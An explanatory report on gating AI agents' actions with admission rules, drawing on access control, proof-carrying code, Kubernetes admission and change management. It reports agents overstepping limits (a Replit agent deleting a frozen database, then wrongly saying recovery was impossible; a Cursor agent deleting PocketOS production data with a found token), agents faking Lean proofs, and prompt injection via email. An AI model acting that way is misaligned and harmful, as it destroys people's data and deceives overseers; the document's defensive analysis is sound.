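# Admission Rules and Required Evidence for Authorising the Actions of AI Agents

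## What an admission rule decides

An AI agent is a system, usually built around a language model, that proposes actions with effects outside itself, such as changing a database, paying a bill or sending an email. An admission rule sets the conditions and evidence required before a given kind of action may run. A separate component called the gate, which the agent does not control, applies the rule to each request. This arrangement draws on access control, the branch of computer security that governs who may use what, and on change management, the process engineering teams use to approve changes to live systems.

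Suppose a company keeps its orders in PostgreSQL, an open-source database. One server, the primary, accepts every change, and a second, the standby, receives copies. The primary stops responding, and an agent that looks after the company's servers proposes to promote the standby, making it the new primary. The company allows the agent to do this, but the agent has not shown that the standby is up to date or that the old primary is "fenced", meaning cut off so that it cannot come back and resume accepting changes.

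Either omission can cause the company to lose data. A standby may lag behind the primary when it is promoted. CloudNativePG is a tool for running PostgreSQL on clusters, and its manual, *Automated failover*, says to expect some data loss in that case unless the servers were copying synchronously. A worse danger arises if the old primary restarts and nothing tells it that it has been replaced. PostgreSQL's *Failover* warns that both servers may then act as primary, causing confusion and eventually data loss. Promoting a standby takes a single command, but PostgreSQL leaves it to the operator to prevent this conflict.

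*Cognitive Admission Control* (He and Yu, 2026) starts from the same case and proposes a gate that ties each risky action to the evidence it needs. The case raises three questions that are easy to confuse.

- Who is asking? The gate has to establish that the request comes from this agent and not from something posing as it.
- May this agent do this kind of thing? The company's list of permissions holds the answer, and it may stay the same for months.
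- Is this promotion ready to run now? That depends on the state of two servers, and the answer can change within seconds.

*The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) defines "authenticate" as verifying the identity of whoever makes a request, and "authorize" as granting access. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) makes the same distinction for AI agents: knowing which agent sent a request does not establish that the agent is allowed to carry it out.

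Readiness has no such settled name, and it differs from technical possibility. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) separates permission from "operational feasibility" and notes that a permitted request can be temporarily impossible to execute. The promotion has the opposite problem. The command may succeed while the old primary is still running, so something other than the command has to check whether it is.

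### One tool call, from proposal to effect

The agent proposes an action as a tool call, a structured message that names an operation and its arguments. In the usual arrangement, as Surapani and colleagues describe it, developers give the model a list of tool definitions, the model emits a call, and a host program executes it and returns the result. The gate goes between the call and its execution.

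Before a program can check the call against a rule, the call has to become a typed request, with the action and its arguments in named fields that each hold a fixed type of value. A program can't compare "Please fail over the orders database, it's urgent" with a rule, but it can compare a request that gives the operation "promote", the cluster "prod-cluster-a", the target "standby-2" and the agent's identity. He and Yu also include the goal, the limits on the operation and the version of the system's state that the agent was working from.

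Evidence items accompany the request, or the gate obtains them. An evidence item records one claim, along with its kind, issuer, scope and time. The issuer is the person or system that produced the record and is responsible for it. Here, one item might be a reading from the database's monitoring system showing that standby-2 in prod-cluster-a was zero bytes behind at 14:03:07. The maximum age at which a reading still counts is its freshness limit, which is two seconds in He and Yu's sample rule, a figure they offer only as an illustration. A separate item must show that the old primary is fenced, because lag readings cannot show this, however many the agent takes.

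The gate then returns one of three basic outcomes: it allows the action, sends it to a person or other reviewer, or denies it. *Before the Tool Call* (2026) calls these allow, escalate and deny. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (2026) describes a gateway for agents that manage Kubernetes, software for running programs across many machines. Its sample policy allows an agent to read within its own area, requires human approval for disruptive actions on live systems, and denies any request to scale a service to zero, which would shut down every running copy of it.

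Our promotion request has a good lag reading but no evidence about fencing, so it must not get "allow". Whoever writes the rule decides whether it should get "review" or "deny". Some designs, including He and Yu's, can also send a request back with a list of the missing evidence.

Suppose the fencing record arrives and the gate allows the action. The gate then issues an execution permit, a short-lived permission for this one promotion, and the call goes to the database under credentials that the agent never holds. The action takes effect only when the standby starts accepting changes. The facts can change in the short time between the check and that moment.

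### What makes a rule binding

Even a well-drafted rule controls an agent's actions only if every governed action must go through the gate, the agent cannot alter the gate or hold the gate's credentials, and actions the gate does not recognise are blocked by default.

Much of this is old. *Rationale Behind the Evaluation Classes*, a chapter of the US government's early criteria for secure computers, traces the idea of a "reference monitor" to a report that James P. Anderson & Co. produced for the US Air Force in October 1972. The modern version of the requirement, in CSF Tools' *AC-25*, is a monitor that nobody can tamper with, that checks every access, and that is small enough to analyse and test completely. Refusal by default comes from Saltzer and Schroeder's design principles, which also include "complete mediation", which means checking every access to every object, even during recovery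 and maintenance.

Coverage is probably the easiest of the conditions to lose without noticing. An agent with a command line on the standby's machine may be able to run the promotion command there without the gate ever receiving a request. *aiAuthZ* (2026) states that its gateway governs only the tools routed through it, and offers three remedies of increasing strength. A scanner can flag built-in tools that duplicate the governed ones, a locked-down network can leave the gateway as the agent's only way out, or the gateway can hold all the credentials so that a call that bypasses it has none to use. *Sovereign Execution Broker* (2026) applies the same idea at the target, where every path that can make changes accepts only the broker's credentials.

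A proof about the gate does not remove this dependence. *Stop Means Stop* (2026) proves that its gate enforces four stated properties if every operation with outside effects waits for the gate's release. Meeting that condition is an engineering task. The paper supplies a program that looks for direct calls that bypass the gate, but by the paper's own account the program misses calls whose destination the software chooses while running, as well as anything inside third-party code.

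A gate's position also affects what it can check. Surapani and colleagues compare six positions and find that gates near the model tend to have more of the task's context but less power to stop the action. Gates near the resource tend to have a firm boundary but often receive little more than the name of the credential's holder. They recommend using gates at several layers.

An admission rule must be independent of the agent, so it cannot be just a sentence in the agent's instructions. *Ring-0 by Default* (2026) explains that a rule in the prompt reaches the model in the same input as the untrusted material it should control, so a hostile document can override the rule however carefully it is worded. Surapani and colleagues acknowledge that training reduces how often models propose forbidden actions, but it does not guarantee compliance. In He and Yu's design, the agent can still collect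 readings and suggest checks, but it cannot choose which conditions apply or mark them as met.

The argument for refusing by default is that mistakes are easier to notice. An error in a list of permitted actions tends to block something legitimate, and somebody soon complains, whereas an error in a list of forbidden actions lets something through, which, as Saltzer and Schroeder observed, may go unnoticed in normal use. The case is stronger for agents because nobody could keep a list of prohibitions up to date as new tools appear. Surapani and colleagues cite a count of 177,436 agent tools that developers created between November 2024 and February 2026 in public repositories for the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting models to tools. *Before the Tool Call* extends the principle to the gate's own failures, so that the gate denies an action if the rules are unavailable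 or the agent's identity record has expired.

Default refusal does not protect against an action that someone has wrongly classified as harmless. He and Yu allow lighter checks for minor operations, but state that their guarantees do not cover misclassification. They also warn against treating every read as minor, since reading can disclose secrets or slow a system down.

### Why permission does not establish readiness

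It is tempting to think that a sufficiently careful permission system would make a separate readiness question unnecessary. He and Yu have a short argument against this. Fix a request *q*, and let α(*q*, *s*) stand for everything the permission check receives when the world is in state *s*. Take two states. In *s*₁ the old primary is fenced; in *s*₂ it is still running. The agent, the database and the permission to promote are the same in both, and these are all that the check receives, so

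α(*q*, *s*₁) = α(*q*, *s*₂).

The check receives the same inputs in *s*₁ and *s*₂, so it gives the same answer in both. If it allows the promotion in *s*₁, it also allows it in *s*₂, where the promotion is dangerous. An "allow" therefore cannot establish that the old primary is fenced.

The proof is nearly trivial, but it rules out some popular remedies. Neither a more elaborate rule language nor longer deliberation over the same inputs helps, because those inputs do not include the deciding fact.

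*DEPUTYBENCH* (Zhao and Lin, 2026) tests agents on the same pattern. Each task is set in two simulated companies with the same request, policies and tools, but a record somewhere in the company's systems makes the request legitimate in one and illegitimate in the other. In 140 of the 142 tasks, the agent's starting inputs are byte-for-byte identical in both companies. A fixed check on that text must give the same answer both times, so it gets at most one of the two right. A random check that allows the request with probability *r* gets both right with probability *r*(1 − *r*), which is at most one quarter. A text classifier that Zhao and Lin trained on the tasks got half of the individual cases right, but never both cases in a pair.

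The hidden fact in those tasks often concerns permission itself, such as whether a customer has consented. The argument is therefore about missing information, however it is labelled, and He and Yu acknowledge this limit. A permission check that receives the missing facts can establish readiness. For example, if its inputs include the fencing status, it can distinguish the two states. Access control can already take live conditions into account, and a single policy engine, the program that evaluates the rules, can check both permission and readiness.

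Working tools do this, including Patroni, a program that manages PostgreSQL servers. According to Ubuntu's *Switchover / failover*, the manual for a packaged version of PostgreSQL, an administrator can hand the primary role only to a healthy standby that copies synchronously. Otherwise, Patroni rejects the request and gives the reason. The facts must also be true, because a signed but false statement that the old primary is fenced would satisfy a rule that requires that statement.

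Recent tests suggest that agents left to gather the facts themselves often act before they have done so. *From Evidence to Action* (Lin, Cao and colleagues, 2026) ran ten combinations of model and controlling software through 656 simulated cases. In tasks that called for a single action, the agents that acted did so before the required evidence was complete in 37.0 to 66.9 percent of attempts. When they acted with the evidence complete, nine of the ten combinations succeeded at least 93 percent of the time. When one decisive record was made unavailable in 43 cases, the three combinations tested still acted in about half of the runs. Poor judgement does not seem to be the only cause. Three combinations were right at least 95 percent of the time when asked to judge a fixed proposal, but succeeded at most 52 percent of the time on the same cases when they had to investigate and act themselves.

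Zhao and Lin found something similar in 11 newer configurations, among them GPT 6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon. When the request was illegitimate, 78.3 percent of the agents' violations came from opening a protected record too early and only 9.3 percent from making a wrong decision despite sufficient evidence. The first figure is partly due to the test's design, since 42 of its 100 main tasks restrict reading. I think a separate experiment on 12 such tasks is more telling. Zhao and Lin told four models which checks to make, without revealing the results, and the rate of success in both halves of a pair rose from between 30.6 and 86.1 percent to at least 97 percent. Like an admission rule, their checklist named the evidence in advance, but because it was only text in a prompt, it could not force the models to obtain that evidence.

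The promotion rule has had fixed terms so far: zero lag, a reading no more than two seconds old, and the old primary fenced. A program can apply such a rule identically every time, and *Before the Tool Call* requires decisions to be made this way, without a model. The alternative is for a person or a reviewer model (a language model that assesses another agent's proposed action) to judge each case. During an outage, for example, an engineer might decide that losing four seconds of orders is better than another hour offline. Many systems combine fixed rules with judgement. Saltzer and Schroeder's glossary defines a "prescript" as a rule that someone must follow before gaining access, which gives a person the chance to judge whether the access is needed. Surapani and colleagues propose keeping fixed checks for absolute prohibitions and using a risk score to select which remaining actions need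 further approval.

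## Access control systems that demand proof with a request

The simplest form of access control is a list of who may do what. If a company's list allows a bookkeeper to change the ledger, the system accepts changes requested under her name without checking whether they are correct, so she can enter a false payment as easily as a true one. Since the 1980s, computer scientists have designed several systems that also require evidence for the particular request, in a form that a program can check.

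### Certified procedures and divided duties

In 1987, David Clark of MIT and David Wilson of the accounting firm Ernst and Whinney published *A Comparison of Commercial and Military Computer Security Policies*. Military systems concentrated on keeping secrets from people without clearance. Clark and Wilson argued that businesses worry more about fraud and error, and that accountants already had good defences against both. Specialists met that October to discuss the paper and start work on a definition of information integrity, according to NIST's *Report of the Invitational Workshop on Integrity Policy in Computer Information Systems*.

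In the Clark–Wilson model, users can change important data only through certified procedures, which are programs that someone has examined and found to turn valid data into valid data. Each permission is a triple that names a user, a procedure and the data on which that user may run it. Another kind of program checks that the data are valid to begin with. If they are, and every procedure preserves validity, the data stay valid however many procedures users run.

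The model also divides duties between people. Suppose a company orders 20 disks at €200 each.

| Procedure | Who may run it | What it records |
|---|---|---|
| Approve order | Purchasing manager | 20 disks at €200 each |
| Record delivery | Warehouse clerk | 18 disks arrived |
| Record invoice | Invoice clerk | The supplier asks for €4,000 |
| Pay | Accounts manager | A payment, if the other records support it |

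The payment procedure compares the other three records before it pays. Here it rejects the €4,000 payment because two disks are missing and the records support at most €3,600. The accounts manager has permission to run the procedure but cannot supply the required evidence, which has to come from three other people.

If one person could run all four procedures, she could order from a company that does not exist, record a delivery that never happened and pay the invoice, and the records would agree. If a different person runs each procedure, the same fraud requires a conspiracy. Clark and Wilson also bar whoever certifies a procedure from running it. Software teams apply a similar rule when they stop developers from approving the release of their own changes.

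The invoice comes from outside the company, and nobody has vetted its contents. A procedure that takes in such data must therefore either turn them into a valid record or reject them. The same requirement suits an AI agent, because the payment it proposes may be based on an email from a stranger.

The model does not guarantee that the certification was done well. A person has to read and understand the payment procedure, and do so again whenever a programmer changes it. The model also does not prevent the warehouse clerk from miscounting.

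### The requester finds the proof

George Necula's *Proof-Carrying Code* (1997) replaces the person who reads the procedure with a program that checks a proof. Necula was concerned with untrusted code running in the kernel, the core of an operating system, where one stray memory access can do great damage. A digital signature can show who produced the code, but Necula considered this weak protection because even trusted people and their compilers make mistakes.

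The system that will run the code, called the host, first publishes a safety policy. The code's author writes a program and a proof that it obeys the policy, and sends both to the host. The host uses the program to compute a logical statement that is true only if the program is safe, then checks that the proof establishes that statement. If the check succeeds, the program can run any number of times without further checks. If an attacker tampers with the code or the proof, either the check fails or the altered code is still safe.

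This works because checking a proof is usually much easier than finding one. The author may need a long search, or human help, but only has to succeed once. The host needs only a small checker, and Necula estimates that a naive version of its core would fit in a couple of pages of code. *Safe Kernel Extensions Without Run Time Checking*, an earlier paper by Necula and Peter Lee, tested the method on packet filters, small programs that select network traffic. Each proof took 1 to 3 milliseconds to check and only had to be checked once. The filters could then run as hand-tuned machine code, which made them ten times faster than equivalents in the interpreted language that operating systems commonly used for safety.

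A proof covers only what the policy requires. Necula's main example is a function that adds up a list of numbers, and the policy requires it to read only valid memory and return an integer. A function that always returned zero would also satisfy this policy. Necula doubted that this way of generating proofs would scale to programs of realistic size, and hoped that compilers would eventually produce the proofs as they translated the code.

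Appel and Felten (1999), in *Proof-Carrying Authentication*, applied the same division of labour to access requests. In their example, Alice wants to read the file foo on Bob's server. Bob doesn't know Alice's cryptographic key, but trusts Charlie, a certification authority, to say which key belongs to whom. Three definitions set up the argument:

- keybind(*k*, *p*) means that if key *k* signs a statement, then *p* says it.
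- *p* controls *F* means that if *p* says *F*, then *F* holds.
- trustedCA(*c*) means that *c* controls every statement of the form keybind(*k*, *p*).

Bob's own database contains three assumptions:

- A1: trustedCA(Charlie)
- A2: keybind(*K*c, Charlie)
- A3: Alice controls (read foo)

Alice sends two signed statements with her request:

- S1: *K*a signed (read foo)
- S2: *K*c signed keybind(*K*a, Alice)

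Her proof then has five steps:

1. Charlie says keybind(*K*a, Alice), by A2 and S2.
2. Charlie controls keybind(*K*a, Alice), by A1.
3. keybind(*K*a, Alice), by steps 1 and 2.
4. Alice says (read foo), by step 3 and S1.
5. read foo, by A3 and step 4.

Bob's server checks the two signatures and the five steps, then sends the file. It never has to search for a proof that Alice is allowed access, which matters because Appel and Felten chose a logic so expressive that no algorithm can find a proof of every true statement in it. That expressiveness lets people define their own kinds of permission, such as a new form of group membership, and send the definitions with the proof. Bob's server can check a request that uses definitions new to it because every proof is built from the same few basic rules.

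Appel and Felten's system needs little code. They wrote the logic's rules in 46 lines, excluding arithmetic, and the proof-checking algorithm took 1,540 lines. Alice's proof was 123 words of code. Bauer, Schneider and Felten later built and measured a working system for websites based on the same ideas, which they described in *A General and Flexible Access-Control System for the Web* (2002).

The logic can also express time limits and delegation, both of which an agent's gate needs. Charlie can sign a statement that holds only until Bob's clock reads *T*. Alice can say that her assistant controls (read foo), and the assistant can then build a proof that includes her statement. A stricter version of "says" counts only what someone has signed directly, which prevents the assistant from passing the right to anyone else. Surapani and colleagues want every consequential action by an agent to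 be traceable to a human and limited to what that human delegated. A chain of signed statements is one way for a program to check this.

Alice's proof shows that access follows from Bob's assumptions and the two signatures. If Charlie has certified an impostor's key, the impostor gets a valid proof. The logic also treats "read foo" as a label and does not represent what reading the file would do. To use the method to check whether a database is ready to be promoted, a company would have to add an assumption such as "the fencing service controls (the old primary is fenced)", and the proof would then be only as reliable as that service.

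### Admission control in Kubernetes

Kubernetes inspects the contents of each request to change the cluster of machines it manages, though it does not require a logical proof. CyberDefenders' *Kubernetes with Admission Controllers* explains that every write to the cluster's records goes through the same stages in the same order. The first two are authentication and authorisation, which checks whether the user may perform an operation, such as "create", on a kind of object. Neither stage examines the object itself, so both would let a user who may create programs in the cluster create any program.

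Admission comes next and does read the object. It has two phases, which Kubernetes (2018) calls mutation and validation. Mutation can alter the request or reject it. For example, one standard component looks up which machines a section of the cluster may use and adds that restriction to each new program. Validation can only accept or reject. All mutation happens first, so that validation checks the object as the cluster will store it. The order of components within mutation also matters, because two of them may change the same field. If any component in either phase rejects the request, Kubernetes rejects the whole request and returns an error.

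Companies can add their own checks by writing a simple rule inside Kubernetes or by setting up what Kubernetes' *Dynamic Admission Control* calls an admission webhook, an outside service that decides on each request the cluster sends it. A webhook suits a rule that depends on records stored elsewhere, such as a signed record of how a piece of software was built.

Suppose an agent asks to run version 4.2 of a company's order service in production. The company's rule might read:

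- The request must identify the software by its digest, a fingerprint computed from its exact contents.
- A build record must exist for that digest.
- The company's build service must have signed the record.
- The record must name the order service's own source code repository and a commit, or saved version, from its release branch.

Someone could later attach the label "4.2" to different software, so a mutating webhook can replace the label with the digest of the software it currently points to. A validating webhook can then check for a record of that digest signed by the build service. If the agent built the software on its own machine, there is no such record, and the cluster rejects the request even though the agent has permission to deploy.

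A valid signature proves that someone with the build service's key signed this record and that nobody has altered it since. The digest ties the record to these exact bytes. In Appel and Felten's terms, the signature and digest establish that the build service *says* the software came from a certain commit. To conclude that it did, the company has to assume that the build service *controls* such statements. That assumption fails if an intruder has taken over the build service or stolen its key, and checking the signature would not reveal either.

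A true record shows the software's origin, but the source code may still be untested or contain a serious bug. The record for a two-year-old version with a known security hole is also still authentic and satisfies the rule above. To guard against these problems, a company has to require further evidence, such as a test result for the same digest or a minimum version number.

### A proof with every tool call

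*Proof-Carrying Contracts* (Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi, 2026) applies Necula's method to AI agents. The agent runs inside a gate called the Airlock, and each of its tool calls must carry a proof that the call complies with an agreed contract. In the paper's main example, a travel agency's agent arranges a three-night trip for a family. The contract limits commitments to €2,000 including fees, and allows the agent to send the passport only to the consulate and to book only hotels with a recorded rating of at least 7 out of 10.

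The Airlock itself works out what the agent has to prove. The contract supplies a condition C, which is true of acceptable states and false of breaches. Each tool comes with a model D, where D(*i*, *s*, *s*′) means that a call with input *i*, starting in state *s*, could pass through or end in state *s*′. The call is admissible in state *s* if

∃*s*′ D(*i*, *s*, *s*′) and ∀*s*′ (D(*i*, *s*, *s*′) ⇒ C(*s*′)).

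The first half requires the model to cover the call. Without this requirement, a call with no modelled outcomes would pass automatically, because no outcome could break the contract. The second half requires every state the call could produce, including intermediate states, to satisfy the contract.

The agent sees only part of the state, its view *v*, so it has to prove that the call is admissible in every state that matches *v* and satisfies C while the contract is running. In the database promotion example, suppose C forbids two primaries at once and the agent's view does not include whether the old primary is fenced. A state in which the old primary is still running matches that view, and promotion from there could produce two primaries. The statement the agent has to prove is therefore false, so no valid proof exists and the promotion cannot run. A permission check without that fact might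 have allowed it.

Ciliberto and colleagues illustrate the method with a sample session. The travel agent tries to book Hotel Belvedere, which pays the agency a commission, but the hotel has no rating and the Airlock rejects the call. The agent requests a rating and gets 5. When it asks again, it gets the same recorded rating. Later, a malicious email tells the agent to send the passport to a false address. The agent tries to send it but cannot prove that the recipient is approved. The Airlock only checks proofs and does not detect the conflict of interest or the attack.

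The agent can also end the contract by proving that all three nights are booked and the visa is granted. The Airlock holds a €300 fee in escrow and releases it to the agency only after receiving this proof, and the family cannot then withhold it.

The method leaves the agent more freedom than a fixed rule does. A rule that caps each night at €600 keeps the trip within budget, but it also forbids spending €900 on the first night and €500 on each of the other two, a total of €1,900. Under the contract, the agent can book the expensive night by proving that the total stays within €2,000. A program that kept a running total would allow the same bookings, so the example slightly overstates the method's advantage over fixed rules. Ciliberto and colleagues accept that a policy engine can enforce the exact condition when a program can decide it and somebody has worked it out. Their method derives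 the condition automatically, and it still works when no program could decide every case.

In their central theorem, Ciliberto and colleagues prove that the contract's condition holds at every instant while the contract runs, whatever the agent requests and whatever proofs it offers. Their argument resembles Clark and Wilson's in that the contract starts in an acceptable state and each step keeps it acceptable. They had the proofs of their results checked in Lean, the proof language that the agent uses in their example. The theorem needs the first four assumptions below, and the other three extend it to the real world and to every possible agent.

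| Assumption | What it requires | An example of failure |
|---|---|---|
| Sound checking | The checker accepts only correct proofs | A bug lets a false proof through |
| Coverage | Each tool's model includes everything the call could do to the recorded state | A booking adds a fee to the recorded total that the model omits |
| Initialisation and control | The Airlock's own steps start the contract in an acceptable state and keep it there | The Airlock waits past the deadline |
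| Execution integrity | The Airlock runs exactly the call it checked | Someone changes the amount after the check |
| Fidelity | The recorded state describes the world correctly | The hotel charges more than the record shows |
| Adequacy | The contract's condition captures the protection that people want | The contract does not require the flight and hotel dates to match |
| Isolation | The agent has no other way to act | The agent has its own login to the booking site |

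The main advantage of the design is that none of these assumptions requires the agent to be honest or competent. Fidelity and adequacy are probably the hardest to secure, because they depend on hotels, banks and the people who write contracts. Some clauses also rest on judgement. For example, both sides might agree to accept hotel ratings from a language model with a fixed prompt. A bad hotel could then write its description to win a rating of 8, and the proof would be correct about the rating even though the rating is misleading.

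The Airlock must also ensure that the proof establishes the required statement. Ciliberto and colleagues mention a Lean submission system in which agents changed the notation so that a proof of something trivial appeared to prove the required statement. The Airlock avoids this by building the statement itself, using the contract's fixed definitions.

The practical burden of requiring proofs is unknown. An agent that cannot find a proof in time cannot act, even when the action is safe, and no general method finds every proof. Ciliberto and colleagues expect that routine calls will need only simple arithmetic and that AI provers can handle harder ones, but they report no experiments on either. They propose that future tests measure the time and money spent on proofs, and count completed tasks and rejected calls as well as violations, because a gate that refused every call would have no violations.

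## Change management: evidence before a change goes live

Engineering teams had a routine for deciding whether to change a live system long before AI agents existed. A live system, which engineers call "production", is the one customers use, as opposed to the copies kept for development and testing. Whoever wants the change gathers evidence for it, and normally somebody else has to accept that evidence before the change goes live.

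The evidence goes into a change record, which usually has five parts. A description gives the exact commands or code and the reason for them. A list of affected systems covers everything the change could disturb, which is often more than it alters. Test results show what happened when someone tried the change on a copy of the system. A rollback plan explains how to restore the old state if something goes wrong. The approval names the person who accepted the other four parts.

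### One change by three routes

How much of this a team needs in advance depends on the kind of change. ITIL, a widely used body of guidance on running IT services, distinguishes three:

- A standard change is routine and low-risk, and someone has approved the procedure for it in advance. Each time, the team only has to show that the change fits the procedure.
- A normal change needs its own assessment and its own approval.
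- An emergency change cannot wait for a full assessment, because the delay would do serious harm. One person or a small group approves it on the evidence available, and the team completes the record afterwards.

Suppose a shop keeps 40 million orders in one PostgreSQL table. When support staff look up a customer by email address, the database reads every row, which takes nine seconds. An engineer proposes adding an index, a sorted list that lets the database go straight to the matching rows. PostgreSQL's ordinary command for this blocks all changes to the table until it finishes, so the shop could not take orders while it ran. A "concurrent" version lets orders continue, but it takes longer, and if it fails it can leave a broken index that somebody has to remove.

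The same index could go live by any of the three routes, depending on the circumstances.

| | Normal | Standard | Emergency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Situation | The team has never indexed a table this large | The team has a pre-approved procedure for indexes | Slow lookups have overloaded the database, and customers cannot order |
| Description | The concurrent command and the reason for it | The concurrent command and the name of the procedure | The concurrent command and the harm that waiting would do |
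| Affected systems | The orders table, the shop that writes to it and the standby that copies it | The orders table, which is within the procedure's size limit | The orders table; the team checks for others afterwards |
| Test results | On a copy, the build took six minutes, orders continued and lookups fell to 20 milliseconds | A program ran a successful test build on a copy that day | None in advance |
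| Plan for undoing it | Drop the index, which the engineer has tried on the copy | Drop the index, as the procedure specifies | Drop the index |
| Approval | A colleague approves this change | The head of the database team approved the procedure last year | The manager on call approves by phone, and colleagues review the change the next day |

On the normal route, the colleague has to think about this particular index. She might notice that it needs two gigabytes on a disk with only one free, which a test on a copy with more free space would not reveal.

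On the standard route, nobody reviews this particular index beforehand. The head of the database team has already approved the whole class of changes, so the record only has to show that this one belongs to it. The procedure might require the concurrent command, a table of fewer than 100 million rows and a certain amount of free disk space, and a program can check all three. An index on a table of 150 million rows would go back to the normal route, where it could still be approved. In an agent's gate, a standard change corresponds to an action that a fixed rule can allow, and a normal change to one that goes to review.

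The emergency route requires less evidence so that a change can go live sooner. An untested build could put more load on a database that is already struggling, and the manager accepts this risk because the shop is losing orders. The emergency label is also easy to abuse, since anyone whose project is late can claim it. An agent could do the same if it chose the category of its own changes, so the gate or a person has to assign the category.

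An index is an easy case because dropping it loses no data. If the engineer deleted a column instead, adding it back would produce an empty column, and only a backup would restore the contents. The documentation for Replit, a service for building and running apps with an AI agent, lists removing columns that still contain data among the changes that need care. It also lists renaming a column, because the publishing process drops the data unless the user confirms that the change is a rename. A change described as a rename can therefore delete data, and testing it on a copy of the real data is a good way to find out whether it does.

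### Why the author does not approve the change

The person who writes a change tends to test for the problems they have already thought of, and a colleague may think of others. Involving a second person also makes fraud harder because the two would have to collude, which is why Clark and Wilson divided the steps of a payment among several employees.

Official rules require much of this. NIST's *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* is the US government's main catalogue of security measures. Its measures include using software to "prohibit changes to the system until designated approvals are received" and requiring organisations to "test, validate, and document changes to the system before finalizing the implementation". CSF Tools' *CM-3* lists the testing measure for systems where a failure would do moderate or high damage. The catalogue also includes analysing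 a change's effects on security and privacy beforehand, and keeping earlier configurations so that organisations can go back to them.

NIST describes "dual authorization" for components that an organisation considers especially sensitive, in which two qualified people must approve and implement a change and both are accountable for it. Each must be skilled enough to tell whether the change correctly implements what the organisation approved, so someone who cannot read the code cannot be the second approver. NIST also suggests rotating the pairs to make collusion harder.

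The catalogue lets each organisation decide which changes need control, who approves them and how long to keep the records. NIST updated the catalogue in August 2025 to improve the security and reliability of software updates (NIST, 2025). *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* (NIST, 2020), the page that tracks the catalogue's revisions, does not list these change-control measures among the existing controls whose text changed.

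Agents make it less obvious who the author of a change is. Suppose a developer asks an agent for a change, reads the result and approves it. Her review may catch mistakes reasonably well, because she did not write the code and may read it with fresh eyes. It does not protect against fraud, because she can ask the agent for whatever she likes and then approve it. A company that wants protection against both mistakes and fraud still needs another person, or a check she cannot influence.

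### Approval boards and what surveys found

A change advisory board, a committee from outside the team that wrote the change, traditionally approves important changes. The board often meets on a schedule, so a change that is ready on Wednesday may wait until the following Tuesday.

The best-known evidence on these boards comes from DORA, a research programme that surveys people who build and run software. The *2019 Accelerate State of DevOps Report* (Forsgren, Humble and Frazelle, 2019) uses six years of data from more than 31,000 professionals. DORA's guidance based on that report says that approval by an outside board or a senior manager had a negative effect on delivery performance, which covers how quickly and reliably teams get changes to users. DORA found no evidence that more formal outside review was associated with a lower change fail rate, the share of changes that cause a failure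 in production.

*Accelerate* (2018), an earlier book by Forsgren, Humble and Kim from the same programme, reported a similar pattern. It found that outside approval was correlated with slower delivery, less frequent releases and slower recovery from failures, but not with the change fail rate, according to a passage reproduced in sysdesign-wiki's *External approval ineffectiveness*.

DORA's explanation is that delay makes changes larger. If a team has to wait a week for approval, it saves up a week's work and releases it all at once. A release with 30 changes is harder to review than one with a single change, and when it fails, the team has 30 possible causes to check. DORA says its data supported this explanation. It also suggests that board members are often too far from the work to understand what a change will do.

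These survey correlations do not show that boards cause slow or unreliable delivery. A bank with old, fragile software may set up a board because its changes keep failing, and would then have both a board and many failures even if the board helped. Each respondent also reports on both their company's approval process and its performance, so someone frustrated with the process may give low marks to both. A survey that finds no link between boards and fewer failures could also miss a modest benefit. Randomly assigning similar teams to different approval processes would provide much stronger evidence.

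Other sources support this. Puppet's *2020 State of DevOps Report* (2020) found that firms with the most developed engineering practices were nearly three times as likely as the least developed to have highly effective change management. The firms with the most effective processes emphasised automated testing and relied much less on manual approval. However, Puppet sells automation software, so it had an interest in that finding. Team Topologies' *When DORA metrics meet governance in banking* reports that the UK's financial regulator, the Financial Conduct Authority, also found boards largely ineffective as a control. A regulator has less reason than a software vendor to want fewer approvals, so its finding is more persuasive.

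DORA recommends that a colleague review each change during development, with the approval recorded in the team's development tools, and that automated tests catch bad changes early. It treats this peer review as a way to meet the rule that a change's author and approver must be different people. It also recommends making the regular process fast enough for emergencies, which would leave little reason for a route with weaker checks.

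DORA also found that teams perform better when they clearly understand how to get a change approved, even if the process stays formal. A gate that lists missing evidence, as He and Yu's can, may help agents in the same way.

The findings apply only partly to such a gate. A gate that checks a test result in a second does not cause the week-long delay that DORA blames for large releases. The doubt about distant reviewers applies more directly, because a person who receives an agent's request with little context is in much the same position as a board member.

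### When agents damaged production

In July 2025, the software entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was trying out Replit's agent when it deleted a live database. Fortune (2025) reported that the database held records on more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies. The project was under a "code and action freeze", and the agent had instructions not to proceed without human approval. According to heise online's *Artificial intelligence*, the app was only a demonstration, but Lemkin lost about 100 hours of work.

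A change record for this deletion would have been almost empty. Nobody had approved the deletion, and the freeze seems to have been only an instruction to the agent, with no outside control to enforce it. According to heise online, Replit was then using one database for previews, testing and production, so there was no separate copy on which to test the deletion.

The agent told Lemkin that restoring the deleted data would not work, but he recovered it anyway. An agent's word that an action can or cannot be undone is therefore poor evidence. A recent record of someone restoring the database from a backup would be much better.

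Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, responded by announcing automatic separation of development and production databases, better recovery tools and a planning-only mode for the agent. According to Replit's current documentation, the agent cannot modify the production database. It can restructure the development database, and those changes reach production when the user publishes the app. Before applying them, Replit flags any that could remove data, offers a test on a migrated copy of production and waits for the user's approval.

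Most parts of a change record are now present. The approval is probably the weak point, because the user who asked for the change also approves it, and many people use such services because they cannot read database code.

In April 2026, an AI agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, which makes software for car rental firms. Its founder, Jer Crane, recounts in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data* that the agent was working in staging, a rehearsal copy of the company's system, when a login problem stopped it. The agent decided to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company's hosting provider. It found a token, a digital key that lets a program send Railway commands, in an unrelated file and used it to delete the volume, which held production data. The deletion took nine seconds.

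The agent was Cursor, a coding tool, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, and Crane had given it explicit safety rules. When he asked it to explain, it said it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging and had not checked. A model's account of its own reasons may be unreliable, but the outcome shows that the agent could delete the volume without evidence of which environment it belonged to. Nobody had asked for the deletion or approved it.

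PocketOS at first had to rely on a three-month-old backup. People arrived to collect rental cars from businesses that used PocketOS, and those businesses had no record of the rentals. Railway, the hosting company, later recovered all the data, according to Abdelwahab in the company's own account, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*.

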